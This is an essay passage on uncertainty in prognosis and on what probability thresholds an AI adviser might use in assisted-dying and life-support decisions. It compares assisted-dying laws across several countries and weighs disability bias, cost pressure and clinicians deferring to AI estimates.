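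Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) quotes the surgeon and MP Zubir Ahmed, who said in the Commons debate that when he is asked whether someone has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right." This is a good objection to treating the six-month line as precise, but a weaker one to the belief that these patients will not recover, because most people who outlive such a forecast still have the disease.

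### No prospect of improvement

The Dutch and Belgian laws, both from 2002, do not require the patient to be dying. In the Netherlands, the doctor must be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement, and must conclude together with the patient that there is no reasonable alternative. Belgian law has a similar test. Its usual English translation describes the patient's condition as "medically futile", but the law sets no threshold for futility.

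Guidance for Dutch psychiatrists says that a reasonable alternative must offer a real prospect of improvement within a foreseeable time, with a burden proportionate to the expected benefit. These criteria are close to the quantities in the break-even formula, but the guidance gives no numbers and leaves the weighing to the doctor and the patient.

A patient can decline a harsh treatment that rarely works and still qualify for assisted dying, but declining an easy one that often works would normally rule it out. The Dutch Supreme Court took this view in 1994, in the case of Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who had helped a grieving but physically healthy woman to die. The court held that, in principle, mental suffering does not count as having no prospect of improvement if the patient has freely refused a realistic alternative.

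### Relief that the patient finds acceptable

Canadian law gives the patient more say. To have a "grievous and irremediable" condition, a person must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability and be in an advanced state of irreversible decline in capability. They must also have lasting suffering that they find intolerable and that nothing can relieve under conditions they consider acceptable. Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners assess all three requirements, but the last depends largely on what the patient is willing to accept.

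The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Carter v. Canada* (2015) that "irremediable" does not require anyone to undergo treatment they find unacceptable. When a patient's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, Canadian law also requires the practitioners to discuss the available ways of relieving the suffering with the patient. The practitioners must agree that the patient has seriously considered these options, but the patient does not have to try them.

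Suppose a 50-year-old woman with a painful, disabling and incurable nerve disease declines an operation with a 30% chance of relieving most of her pain. She would not qualify in Oregon because she is not dying. In the Netherlands, her doctor would have to agree that the chance of relief did not justify the burden of the operation. In Canada, her own judgement would be enough if she met the other conditions. In effect, the Canadian decision rests on the patient's own break-even probability, though she does not have to state it.

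### Canada's exclusion of mental illness

Someone whose only condition is a mental illness cannot currently qualify for assisted dying in Canada. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), when Parliament extended assisted dying to people who are not close to death, it excluded mental illness for two years, until March 2023. It then postponed the end of the exclusion twice, to March 2024 and then to March 2027.

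Bill C-41 would make the exclusion permanent. The government is following a parliamentary committee's June 2026 recommendation to "indefinitely exclude" such applicants, as The Canadian Press reported in *Ottawa should 'indefinitely exclude' people with mental illness from MAID* (2026). The bill would also prevent someone with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet any part of the "grievous and irremediable" test. MPs voted 225 to 89 in November to send it to the Commons justice committee, The Canadian Press reported in *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and the current exclusion will expire in March 2027 unless Parliament acts.

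Three senators on the parliamentary committee disagreed with its report. In their *Dissenting Report*, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026) object that more than two-thirds of the 44 invited witnesses had publicly opposed extending assisted dying to people with mental illness. They add that these witnesses often said it was hard to establish that a mental illness is irremediable, but rarely gave empirical evidence for this. They want the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court.

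Their complaint about the choice of witnesses may be fair, but the published research supports the witnesses on irremediability. No study has found a reliable way to identify people who will never recover from depression.

A better argument against the exclusion is that Canada does not require this kind of forecast for people with physical illnesses. The woman with the nerve disease could decline an operation with a 30% chance of helping her, so it seems inconsistent to turn away someone with depression because a treatment they have refused might work. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that her disease is known to be incurable, while many people recover from depression even after years of failed treatment. Hopelessness is also a symptom of depression and may affect which treatments a person will consider. That is a strong reason to assess people carefully, but a less clear reason to exclude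 everyone whose only illness is mental, including people who have tried every recommended treatment.

The Canadian Psychiatric Association (2026) takes no position on whether people with mental disorders should be eligible for assisted dying. It describes the task as balancing a clinician's duty to offer treatment and hope of recovery with the person's right to make informed decisions about their own suffering. It also warns against discriminatory assumptions about the capacity of people with mental disorders.

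### Second opinions and checks on capacity

In all seven places, at least two practitioners must consider the request. Some also call for a specialist when the outcome is harder to predict. Belgium requires a third doctor, either a psychiatrist or a specialist in the patient's condition, if death is not near. In Canada, if natural death is not reasonably foreseeable and neither assessor has expertise in the condition, they must consult someone who does. Dutch review committees expect doctors to consult an independent psychiatrist when the suffering comes from a psychiatric illness.

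Dutch law requires a doctor to consult a colleague before assisting a death, but the doctor does not have to follow the colleague's advice. In 2016 Scott Kim and colleagues analysed 66 Dutch cases of assisted dying for psychiatric suffering. The doctors involved had disagreed in 24% of the cases, and no independent psychiatrist had taken part in 11%. The disagreements suggest that another doctor might have reached a different decision in about a quarter of these cases, though they do not prove that any of the deaths were mistakes.

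The American laws differ most over who checks a patient's capacity. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2899-F* requires a mental health professional to confirm it for every patient. JURIST's *New York approves 'medical aid in dying' statute, with safeguards* (2026) lists this requirement among several protections the governor negotiated, including an audio or video recording of the patient's spoken request. In Illinois and Oregon, doctors refer patients to a mental health professional only if they doubt the patient's capacity.

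Doctors in Oregon seldom refer patients who request assisted dying for psychological or psychiatric evaluation. Oregon Right to Life, which opposes the state's assisted-dying law, points out that they referred only two in 2025. That year 637 people received prescriptions under the law, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026).

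A small study from 2008 suggests that doctors miss some patients who need a referral, though few referrals could also mean that few patients need one. Linda Ganzini and colleagues interviewed 58 terminally ill Oregonians who had asked for a lethal drug or were seriously considering it, and 15 of them met the criteria for depression. Eighteen of the 58 later received a prescription, including three of those with depression, and all three died by taking the drug. The prescriptions may have been lawful, because people with depression often have capacity. But depression can respond to treatment even when cancer does not, and a routine evaluation would have given these three patients a better chance of being treated for it.

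### Waiting periods and the right to withdraw

Waiting periods mainly test whether the wish to die lasts. In Oregon, a patient makes two spoken requests 15 days apart and one written request in front of two witnesses, as Jeanne told the Irish parliament. Illinois requires five days between the spoken requests. In New York, the pharmacist must normally wait five days after the doctor writes the prescription. All three states make exceptions for patients who may die before the period ends. Oregon Right to Life reports that 30% of Oregon patients received an exemption in 2025.

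A second pathologist might be able to review Margaret's biopsy within a few days, but none of these statutes requires this. Canada's 90 days give doctors more chance to learn about the illness, with time for specialist advice and perhaps for a new drug to take effect. That is still short compared with the three years over which researchers have watched people with treatment-resistant depression improve.

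A case in Ontario, Canada, shows what can go wrong without a waiting period. A committee that advises the province's chief coroner reviewed the death of a woman in her eighties, whom it called Mrs. B. She had asked for assisted dying, then told an assessor that she preferred palliative care, partly because of her religious beliefs. Her husband was exhausted from looking after her, and she could not get a place in a hospice. After another urgent request, two other practitioners approved her, and she died the same day. The first assessor had objected and asked to see her again. Members of the committee thought there had been too little time to explore her circumstances and care needs. Another day might have changed the decision, even though her chance of recovery was never in question.

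All these laws let patients withdraw at any time before the drug is taken or given. In Illinois, the doctor must offer the patient a chance to withdraw at the second spoken request. Patients who are to take the drug themselves can also decide not to take it. In Canada, where a practitioner nearly always gives the drug, the patient must confirm consent immediately beforehand unless they signed a waiver in case they lost capacity.

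Health Canada counted 22,535 requests for assisted dying in its figures for 2024. Of the people who made them, 692 (3%) withdrew, 1,327 (6%) did not qualify, and 4,017 (18%) died of another cause first. The withdrawals show that some people change their minds, but the figures don't measure how many others might have done so with more time.

### What reviewers find afterwards

Dutch doctors must report every assisted death to a regional review committee. In 2024 the committees received 9,958 reports and found that the doctor had not met the legal requirements in six, or about one in 1,700. Unlike Oregon's health authority, the committees judge whether the doctor took enough care in reaching a conclusion, mostly from the doctor's own report. They do not establish whether the conclusion was right, so the figure does not measure how often prognoses are wrong.

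Most of the faults that Dutch review committees find are procedural. David Miller and Scott Kim examined 32 faulted cases published between 2012 and 2016. In 22 of them, the only failures were procedural ones, such as the choice of drugs or the independence of the second doctor. The other ten involved the substance of the law, such as whether the suffering was unbearable or whether an alternative remained.

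One case in Kim's study of psychiatric patients did concern the prognosis. A woman in her eighties with chronic depression died with the help of a doctor who had met her only twice and had not consulted a psychiatrist. The doctor nevertheless reported no doubt about her prognosis. The review committee found that this fell short of the care the law requires. It could criticise the doctor's confidence without deciding whether the woman would have recovered.

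Ontario's committee faced a similar problem when it reviewed the death of a man in his late forties whose health had declined after he received Covid vaccines. Specialists never agreed on a diagnosis, and a post-mortem found no physical cause. Some members questioned how anyone could have established that his condition was incurable. The question is reasonable, because without a diagnosis there is no group of similar patients from which to estimate a chance of recovery.

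The value of a review also depends on its independence. In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered the euthanasia of Godelieva De Troyer, who had lived with depression for about 40 years. The court found a violation in the review of her death, because the doctor who performed the euthanasia co-chaired the commission that examined it and was not required to step aside. It found no violation in Belgium's legal framework or in how doctors had applied it to her.

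### Should refusals and requests need the same certainty?

To obtain a lethal drug, Margaret needs a second doctor, witnesses and a waiting period, although her chance of recovery is close to zero. If she were on a ventilator, she could have it switched off today without any of these, even if she had a 50% chance of recovery.

Some people think it makes little sense to treat assisted dying differently from refusing life-sustaining treatment. In *Carter*, the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that patients who refuse such treatment are no less vulnerable to pressure or poor judgement than those who ask for help to die. If doctors can assess capacity and consent one patient at a time in the first group, they can do so in the second. A mistake is also equally final for patients in both groups.

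The most common reply is that treating a capable patient against her will violates her body, so she can refuse treatment without justifying her choice or meeting any standard of certainty about her prognosis. A request for help to die is different because someone else has to act, and that person may want good grounds for doing so. This explains why Margaret can refuse a ventilator without a legal test of her prognosis, but it does not establish how certain a doctor should be before prescribing a lethal drug.

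Mistaken diagnoses are another reason to treat requests for lethal drugs more strictly than refusals of treatment. Suppose 1,000 people with Margaret's diagnosis decline chemotherapy, and ten of them have a much slower-growing tumour. Those ten will outlive their forecasts, and their doctors may discover the mistake in time to treat them. If all 1,000 took a lethal drug, all ten would die. Even stopping life support sometimes exposes a mistake. When doctors removed Karen Ann Quinlan's ventilator in 1976, they expected her to die, but she breathed on her own and lived for another nine years, though she never regained consciousness.

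This is a good argument for checking the diagnosis more carefully before a lethal prescription, but it does not apply to every refusal of treatment. If Joseph needs the ventilator for another two weeks and would then recover, removing it now will kill him as surely as a drug would. The more a patient needs the treatment, the less time there is to discover a wrong forecast after stopping it.

Joseph's case also shows that the strictest rules do not always cover the decisions with the most uncertainty. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2899-E* bars requests by surrogates or through advance directives, as does Illinois law, so Joseph's brother could not obtain a lethal drug for him in either state, however hopeless the prognosis. But a surrogate can often agree to remove a ventilator without the waiting periods or outside reviews that Margaret's request would involve.

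Some laws do restrict such decisions. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of Nancy Cruzan's wishes, and Public.Law's *ORS 127.505* defines a terminal condition more strictly than Oregon's assisted-dying law does. This definition applies to advance directives and health care representatives, and it requires that death be imminent regardless of treatment and that life support only postpone it. If Joseph had a 2% chance of recovery with continued ventilation, his condition would not meet this definition.

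There is a good case for being stricter when a surrogate decides to stop Joseph's treatment, because Joseph, unlike Margaret, cannot accept the risk of a mistake for himself. If lawmakers want more certainty about prognosis where a mistake would be hardest to justify, they have at least as much reason to require it in his case as before Margaret receives her prescription.

Bill C-41 would make the two kinds of decision harder to separate by letting Canadians request assisted dying in advance, in provinces that pass laws to regulate it. Someone with early dementia could describe the condition in which they would want to die, and after they lost capacity, other people would have to decide whether they had reached it.

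## Which probability thresholds can be defended?

Assisted-dying laws set no maximum chance of recovery. In surveys, doctors and the public have given futility thresholds from 0% to 95%. A developer who gives an AI adviser a threshold therefore has to choose a number and defend it. Some people would reject any number, because they think an AI should never help to end a life or because they think a capable person's choice is enough.

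### An AI should never help to end a life

Someone can hold this view and still accept assisted dying. The main argument is about responsibility. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence, argues that health professionals must answer for their decisions about patients, so they should never delegate treatment decisions to an AI. A doctor who wrongly prescribes a lethal drug can lose a licence or go to prison, and nobody can hold software to account in that way. In an opinion piece for Fox News, physicians add that a computer could never replace the doctor, the patient or the family. They describe bonding with relatives as they work out together what the patient would have said.

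A prohibition is also hard to get around. If the AI's help depends on the chance of recovery, biased records, a faulty model or a relative who types in false information could cause a death by lowering the estimate. With a prohibition, none of these would matter, and a single violation would prove that something was wrong. Margaret loses little if her doctor can do everything the AI declines to do. *AI-Assisted Suicide* treats direct delivery of a lethal drug by an AI as separate from assisted dying and euthanasia. Someone who accepts that distinction could support Margaret's right to a doctor's help and still oppose letting a machine give her the drug.

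The position is weaker when keeping someone alive is also a decision. The Vatican's principle bars an AI from deciding to keep Joseph on the ventilator as much as from deciding to take him off. A rule that allows only one answer can also be cruel. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (Stahl, 2025) illustrates this with the case of Sheila Pouliot, a profoundly disabled, terminally ill woman in a New York hospital in 1999. Her doctors and her surrogate agreed to stop feeding her artificially, but the state attorney general's office advised that the law did not allow it, because she had never been able to consent. Her body could not tolerate normal tube feeding, so the hospital gave her sugar water without protein. This prolonged her life while her muscles and skin broke down, and she cried and moaned in pain. An AI adviser that always opposed stopping life-prolonging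 treatment would have recommended the same.

So the case is strong for forbidding AI systems to give lethal drugs or make the final decision, but much weaker for letting them withhold information or obstruct a refusal of treatment.

### A capable person's choice needs no threshold

On this view, the patient's own values determine the break-even probability. If Margaret turned down a treatment with a 30% chance of success, she would be showing that she dreads the treatment or values what it offers less than other people might, not that she had miscalculated. An AI that opposed her because 30% is above some threshold would be replacing her values with its developer's.

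Medicine already works largely this way. Brendel told the Harvard Gazette that doctors ultimately do what competent patients want, as long as it is medically appropriate or at least not contraindicated. A commentator in Medical Brief applies the same principle to assisted dying, arguing that people are entitled to make fundamental decisions about their own lives, provided there are adequate safeguards.

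Because of that condition, the principle supports refusals more firmly than requests for a drug. A choice can also rest on a false belief. If Margaret thinks she has no chance of recovery when a misdiagnosis gives her a 10% chance, her request may not reflect what she values. Giving her an accurate figure would then help her exercise her autonomy.

Her wishes may also change. Wilson Jones cites estimates that 25% to 77% of terminally ill patients have major depression. The range is so wide that the studies probably measured different things. These figures are a reason to offer treatment and ask again, but not to overrule everyone who is depressed.

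The larger gap is that this position offers no guidance on Joseph, who cannot choose.

### A threshold set by the stakes

Almost everyone would accept some threshold for Joseph. Few people would keep him on a ventilator for years for a one in a billion chance of recovery, and few would remove it at a 90% chance without knowing his wishes. The threshold must lie somewhere between these, and doctors apply one even if they never state a number. *Burying our mistakes* reports a strong link between decisions to limit treatment and a doctor's belief that survival is unlikely (for example, a chance below 10%).

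Some argue that the probability threshold should depend on what the patient could gain or lose. Someone who might live for another ten years has more at stake than someone close to death. English judges seem to reason this way about minimally conscious patients, who show slight signs of awareness. According to *Seeking Certainty?*, judges appear more willing to let treatment stop when the patient has no chance of recovery or is already close to death.

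Wilkinson's position on newborns also relies on a threshold, but one for quality of life. *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate* places this threshold slightly above the point at which the benefits of a life equal its burdens, to allow for the burden of care and for uncertainty about the prognosis and the value of the life.

### What a number assumes

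By the break-even formula, a threshold of *p* means that recovery is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as good as failed treatment is bad. The last column of the table converts this ratio into time, assuming that Joseph would have 20 good years after recovering.

| Threshold | Value of recovery relative to the harm of failed treatment | Loss of good life that would be as bad as failed treatment |
|---|---|---|
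| 10% | 9 times | About 2 years |
| 5% | 19 times | About 1 year |
| 1% | 99 times | 10 to 11 weeks |
| 0.1% | 999 times | About 1 week |

If Joseph would give up about ten weeks of good life to avoid a failed course of intensive care, 1% is roughly the right threshold for him. If he would give up a year, it should be 5%. The right threshold also depends on how much good life a patient could expect after recovering. For someone who could expect only two good years, 1% is right only if they would give up no more than about a week to avoid failed treatment.

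People's answers about thresholds can imply a trade-off they might not defend. More than half of the professionals whom Steinberg and colleagues surveyed wanted a false positive rate of 0.1% or less before withdrawing life support. In the earlier example, where 300 of 1,000 comatose patients would recover, a patient with a bad test result would then have about a 0.1% chance of recovery. Withdrawing life support only when the chance is that low would mean valuing recovery at nearly 1,000 times the harm of failed treatment. Some respondents may have wanted very reliable tests without meaning to endorse that ratio.

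Colleagues can differ just as much. *Healthcare professionals interpersonal variability and determinants of medical decision thresholds* reports a survey of staff at one French centre for high-risk births. Respondents gave the lowest chance of survival without severe lasting health problems at which they thought active treatment of an extremely premature baby was possible. The median answer was 15%, which implies that success is about six times as good as failure is bad. Five people answered 0%, so they would never rule out treatment. One answered 70%, which implies that failure is more than twice as bad as success is good. Parents could therefore get opposite advice depending on who was on duty.

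### Whose values belong in the formula?

Both *V* and *S* should be the patient's own. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* calls decisions in advance care planning "preference-sensitive" because they depend on what patients want, or on how their representatives interpret it, and no objective measure can settle them. Margaret can supply her own values, in words if not in numbers. If Joseph had left a letter, his brother could use it as a guide to Joseph's values.

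When nobody knows the patient's wishes, any default must come from someone else. Doctors could supply it, but their values may differ from their patients'. In the survey by Kadooka and colleagues, 27.0% of the public chose a futility threshold of 0% to 1%, compared with 17.9% of the physicians. Averaging public opinion avoids giving doctors too much influence, but the result mostly reflects the guesses of healthy people. People who have lived with the condition know more about *V*, and survivors of intensive care know more about *S*. Their answers leave out everyone who died or cannot communicate, but are still a better starting point than a developer's intuition.

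### Four proposed rules

The rules in this table are proposals that no law or professional body has adopted. They use the upper 95% confidence bound on the patient's chance of recovery.

| Situation | What the AI does | Probability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for information | Answers | None |
| A capable adult refuses treatment | Reports the chance of recovery and its uncertainty, and has no veto | None |
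| A capable adult requests assisted dying | Leaves the legal decision to human assessors, but asks them for another assessment if the upper bound exceeds the limit | 1% or 5% |
| The patient lacks capacity and nobody knows their wishes | Supports withdrawal if the upper bound is below the limit and independent tests agree, and otherwise suggests a time-limited trial | 1% |

The third rule needs two restrictions. The AI should ask for another assessment only once, because repeated requests would amount to a veto. It should also ask early, so that the assessment can happen during any waiting period the law already requires.

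### Margaret under the rules

If Margaret asks how assisted dying works, the AI explains the law where she lives. If she declines chemotherapy, it tells her what the treatment might achieve and passes her decision to her doctors. It would do the same even if chemotherapy gave her a 50% chance of recovery.

Her request for a lethal drug could trigger another assessment. Her best hope of recovery is that the diagnosis is wrong, so the relevant evidence is how often specialists overturn diagnoses like hers. If they had re-examined 400 similar biopsies and found no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.75%, and the AI would not ask for another assessment under either the 1% or the 5% limit. If they had re-examined only 100 and found no mistakes, the upper bound would be 3%, and the AI would ask under the 1% limit but not the 5% limit. The result would be the same if they had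 found one mistake in 400, because the upper bound would then be about 1.2%. These figures overstate her chance of recovery, since a corrected diagnosis might still be fatal.

Whether 1% or 5% is better depends on how much she would suffer during the review. Suppose that *V* is 20 and that the suffering she expects over her last 12 weeks adds up to 1. A three-day review would then mean 3/84, or about 0.036, of suffering. If the review would catch 80% of mistakes, it is worth 0.8 × 20*p*, or 16*p*, where *p* is the chance that she could recover. The review is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.22%.

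That calculation uses the best estimate of *p*, which is lower than the upper bound. If we start by assuming every rate is equally likely, finding no mistakes in 300 biopsies gives a best estimate of about 0.33% and an upper bound of 1%, while finding none in 60 gives 1.6% and 5%. A 5% limit would therefore rule out some reviews that are well worth three days of Margaret's time, so a 1% limit suits her better. If each day were six times as hard to bear, the review would be worthwhile only if the best estimate were above about 1.3%, and the 5% limit would be closer to right.

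For someone with treatment-resistant depression, the upper bound would far exceed both limits, so the AI would always ask. The third rule would then require an independent psychiatric assessment for every such applicant. The assessors would still make the decision and could approve the request.

### Joseph under the rules

The advice about Joseph depends on how many similar patients received full treatment and what happened to them.

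| Recoveries among similar patients | Upper bound | Do the tests agree? | Advice with a 1% limit | Advice with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 17% | Yes | Trial | Trial |
| 0 of 100 | 3% | Yes | Trial | Supports withdrawal |
| 1 of 400 | 1.2% | Yes | Trial | Supports withdrawal |
| 0 of 400 | 0.75% | Yes | Supports withdrawal | Supports withdrawal |
| 0 of 400 | 0.75% | No | Trial | Trial |

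The first row matches the patients with at least two bad signs by day 14 in the German study by Goetze and colleagues. Larger groups do not solve the problem. For patients without pupil or blink reflexes, the South Korean data give an upper bound of about 1.1%, and adding the German patients who lacked these reflexes in the first week raises it to about 3.4%. An AI that followed the fourth rule strictly would hardly ever support withdrawal on current evidence.

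Expert judgement could supplement the records. In Elmer and colleagues' study of 1,431 deaths after cardiac arrest, every specialist who reviewed the case put the chance of recovery below 1% for 36% of the patients, below 5% for 69%, and below 10% for 86%. If the AI had required unanimity, lowering the limit from 5% to 1% would have changed its advice from withdrawal to a trial for 470 patients.

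Suppose those 470 patients had an average chance of recovery of 1%. Full treatment would have saved about five of them, and about 465 would have gone through it without recovering. A one-week trial would have been better than full treatment. With the values used earlier (*V* = 20, a burden of 0.08 a week, and half of the remaining recoveries each week), the first week is worth 0.1 per patient, which just exceeds its burden, but the second is worth 0.05, which does not. If the average chance were 0.5%, the first week would not be worthwhile either. Some of the 470 would have died during the trial anyway, because the study included deaths from organ failure.

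The fourth rule therefore needs an end point. If Joseph has not improved by the end of the trial and the upper bound is still 3%, the AI should report that figure and leave the decision to his brother and the doctors. If it suggested another trial each time one ended this way, it would behave almost exactly like an adviser following a probability-minimising rule.

Evidence of Joseph's wishes would override the 1% limit. If his brother found a letter in which Joseph refused treatment if his chance of recovery was below 25%, the AI should support withdrawal even when the upper bound on that chance is 3%. If Joseph had instead asked in the letter for every possible chance, the AI should support continuing treatment.

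### One per cent of 50,000 decisions

If an AI supported withdrawal for 50,000 patients who each had a 1% chance of recovery, about 500 people would die who would otherwise have recovered. At 5% the figure would be 2,500, and at 0.1% it would be 50. Only if the estimates are sound should the average chance under the fourth rule be lower than the limit, because the limit applies to the upper bound of each estimate.

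A widely used system could reach 50,000 decisions within a few years. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* cites an American registry that recorded 127,376 cardiac arrests outside hospital in 2020. About 24% of these patients survived to hospital admission. More than 80% of patients whose hearts restart are comatose an hour later, and doctors withdraw life support from 40% to 80% of comatose survivors. These figures suggest roughly 10,000 to 20,000 withdrawals a year, and the registry does not cover the whole country.

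If treatment had continued for all 50,000 patients, 500 would have recovered and 49,500 would have gone through it without recovering. Adding more patients increases both kinds of mistake in the same proportion, so each patient's break-even probability stays the same. The total of 500 lost recoveries, though alarming, is therefore not in itself a reason to lower the threshold.

Scale does make shared errors more dangerous. Doctors' errors partly cancel out. Among the 38 specialists in the study by Elmer and colleagues, one tended to be more pessimistic than the others and two more optimistic, while the rest varied around the middle. Copies of one AI system would all make the same mistake. If it estimated a 1% chance of recovery for patients whose true chance was 3%, the 50,000 withdrawals would include 1,500 patients who would otherwise have recovered, and no one would survive to reveal the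 error. The Vatican also warns that systemic errors in healthcare AI can easily multiply. Developers should therefore test such a system in settings where treatment continues, both before and after hospitals begin to rely on it.

### False precision

Nobody can reliably tell a 0.9% chance of recovery from a 1.1% chance. A threshold that decided by itself whether Joseph lived or died would need that kind of precision. Under the proposed rules, a patient just above the line gets another assessment or a short trial, so a small overestimate usually adds days of treatment or delay. An underestimate is more serious, which is why the rules use the upper bound.

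Consistent answers can also seem more accurate than they are. When Elmer and colleagues showed specialists the same cases again at least a year later, their answers barely changed. But in 46% of cases, specialists who reviewed the same patient differed by at least two steps on a seven-step scale. An AI that gives the same figure every time may be repeating one expert's mistake. It should give Joseph's brother a range rather than a figure as precise as 0.97%.

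### Pressure from cost

*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot programme intended to cut wasteful procedures in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful back condition, needed a steroid injection as part of a planned procedure. Medicare refused to cover it three times, and he learned only after the third refusal that an AI had made the decision. This is only one case, and his life was not at risk, but an insurer or hospital would have a similar reason to cut spending on intensive care.

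Such an organisation could present a change in the threshold from 1% to 5% as a technical adjustment. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, that change would have affected 470 patients. The Vatican rejects using AI to decide who receives treatment when those decisions are based mainly on economic grounds, because this penalises the most fragile. But no health system can pay for everything, and a public body may have good reasons to limit very expensive care. It should state those reasons openly so that people can challenge them, and should not build them into what patients take to be a medical forecast.

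The proposed rules give some protection because none of them lets the AI oppose treatment that a patient wants. Hospitals should also publish the limit and every change to it, and whoever pays for the treatment should not set it. By contrast, a hospital that earns more from each extra day of treatment has a reason to prolong trials, so the end date needs to be fixed in advance.

### Disability and the value of a life

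Disability advocates object that doctors underestimate the quality of disabled people's lives, and that any threshold based on quality of life will repeat the mistake. There is good evidence for the first claim. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 American physicians for *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, and 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. The question combined all kinds of disability, and "worse" included "a little worse". The survey did not link the answers to treatment decisions, but it shows how common the assumption is.

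Many disabled people rate their quality of life higher than outsiders do, a difference researchers call the disability paradox. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites interviews with 153 people with disabilities, in which 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. In another study, more than 70% of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent.

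Part of the explanation is that healthy people imagine only what would change. Someone picturing life in a wheelchair thinks about stairs and forgets about friends, music and food. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* calls this a focusing illusion and adds that healthy people also underestimate how far others adapt. Research the paper cites suggests that any difference in how disabled people use rating scales is not the main reason for the gap. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* also points out that losing the use of one's legs makes a person less healthy but not necessarily worse off.

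The self-reports have limits too. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the progressive nerve disease ALS, argues that people asked about their quality of life describe the good things they still have without weighing them against the bad. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which some people's well-being declined for a long time after they became disabled. Outsiders probably set *V* too low on average, but nobody can say by how much for Joseph.

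Such a bias could easily change a decision. If Joseph would put *V* at 20 and *S* at 1, his break-even probability is 4.8%. A doctor who halved *V* because of Joseph's likely disability would put the break-even probability at 9.1%. At a 6% chance of recovery, the doctor's figures would then favour stopping even though Joseph's own would favour continuing.

Stahl describes a case in which a family believed something similar had happened. Michael Hickson had a brain injury and was blind and paralysed after a cardiac arrest. When he caught Covid-19 in 2020, a doctor told his wife that aggressive treatment would be futile because he did not have much quality of life. She asked whether the doctor meant his paralysis and brain injury, and the doctor said yes. Hickson died without being put on a ventilator. It is unclear whether a ventilator would have saved him, but the doctor's reason was the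 quality of life he had before he caught Covid-19.

For the fourth rule, the safest response is to count any return to consciousness as recovery unless there is evidence that the patient would have rejected such a life. Suppose that none of 400 patients like Joseph became independent again, but 12 regained consciousness and needed daily help. If only independence counts, the upper bound on the chance of recovery is 0.75%, and the AI supports withdrawal. The observed rate is already 3% if consciousness counts, so the AI suggests a trial.

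This default should be easy to override. Stahl warns against confusing the disability critique with the belief that life is worth preserving in any state, since most disabled people can imagine conditions they would find worse than death. The disability scholars Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers, whom Stahl cites, would presume that a patient wants to live but accept many kinds of evidence to the contrary. For Joseph, that evidence could include what he said to friends or how he reacted to a relative's illness. Severe pain should also count as evidence, as Pouliot's case shows.

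The evidence also matters when a capable person refuses treatment. Someone newly paralysed may be imagining a much worse life than most people in that position report. An AI should tell them so and, if they want, put them in touch with people who live with the condition, but they can still refuse treatment.

### Deference to the AI's number

Hannah van Kolfschooten, a legal scholar who has examined the use of AI in Dutch euthanasia practice, says some ethicists think AI could relieve doctors of the burden of complex moral decisions. Critics fear that a doctor who feels relieved of a decision may stop checking it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, participants often switched to the agent's recommendation when it differed from their own first choice.

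Doctors who defer to an AI can cancel much of the benefit of human review. Suppose an AI wrongly supports withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from 100 patients, and doctors judging independently would object in 60 of those cases. If they defer to the AI in half of those 60 cases, they will object in only 30, and 70 patients will die by mistake instead of 40.

One precaution is to have Joseph's doctors and brother record their own views before they see the AI's estimate. Another is to remove the recommendation from the fourth rule, so that the AI reports only the upper bound, the number of patients it is based on and whether the tests agree. Joseph's brother might then learn that none of 400 similar patients recovered and that all the tests agree. He and the doctors would have to decide whether that was enough.
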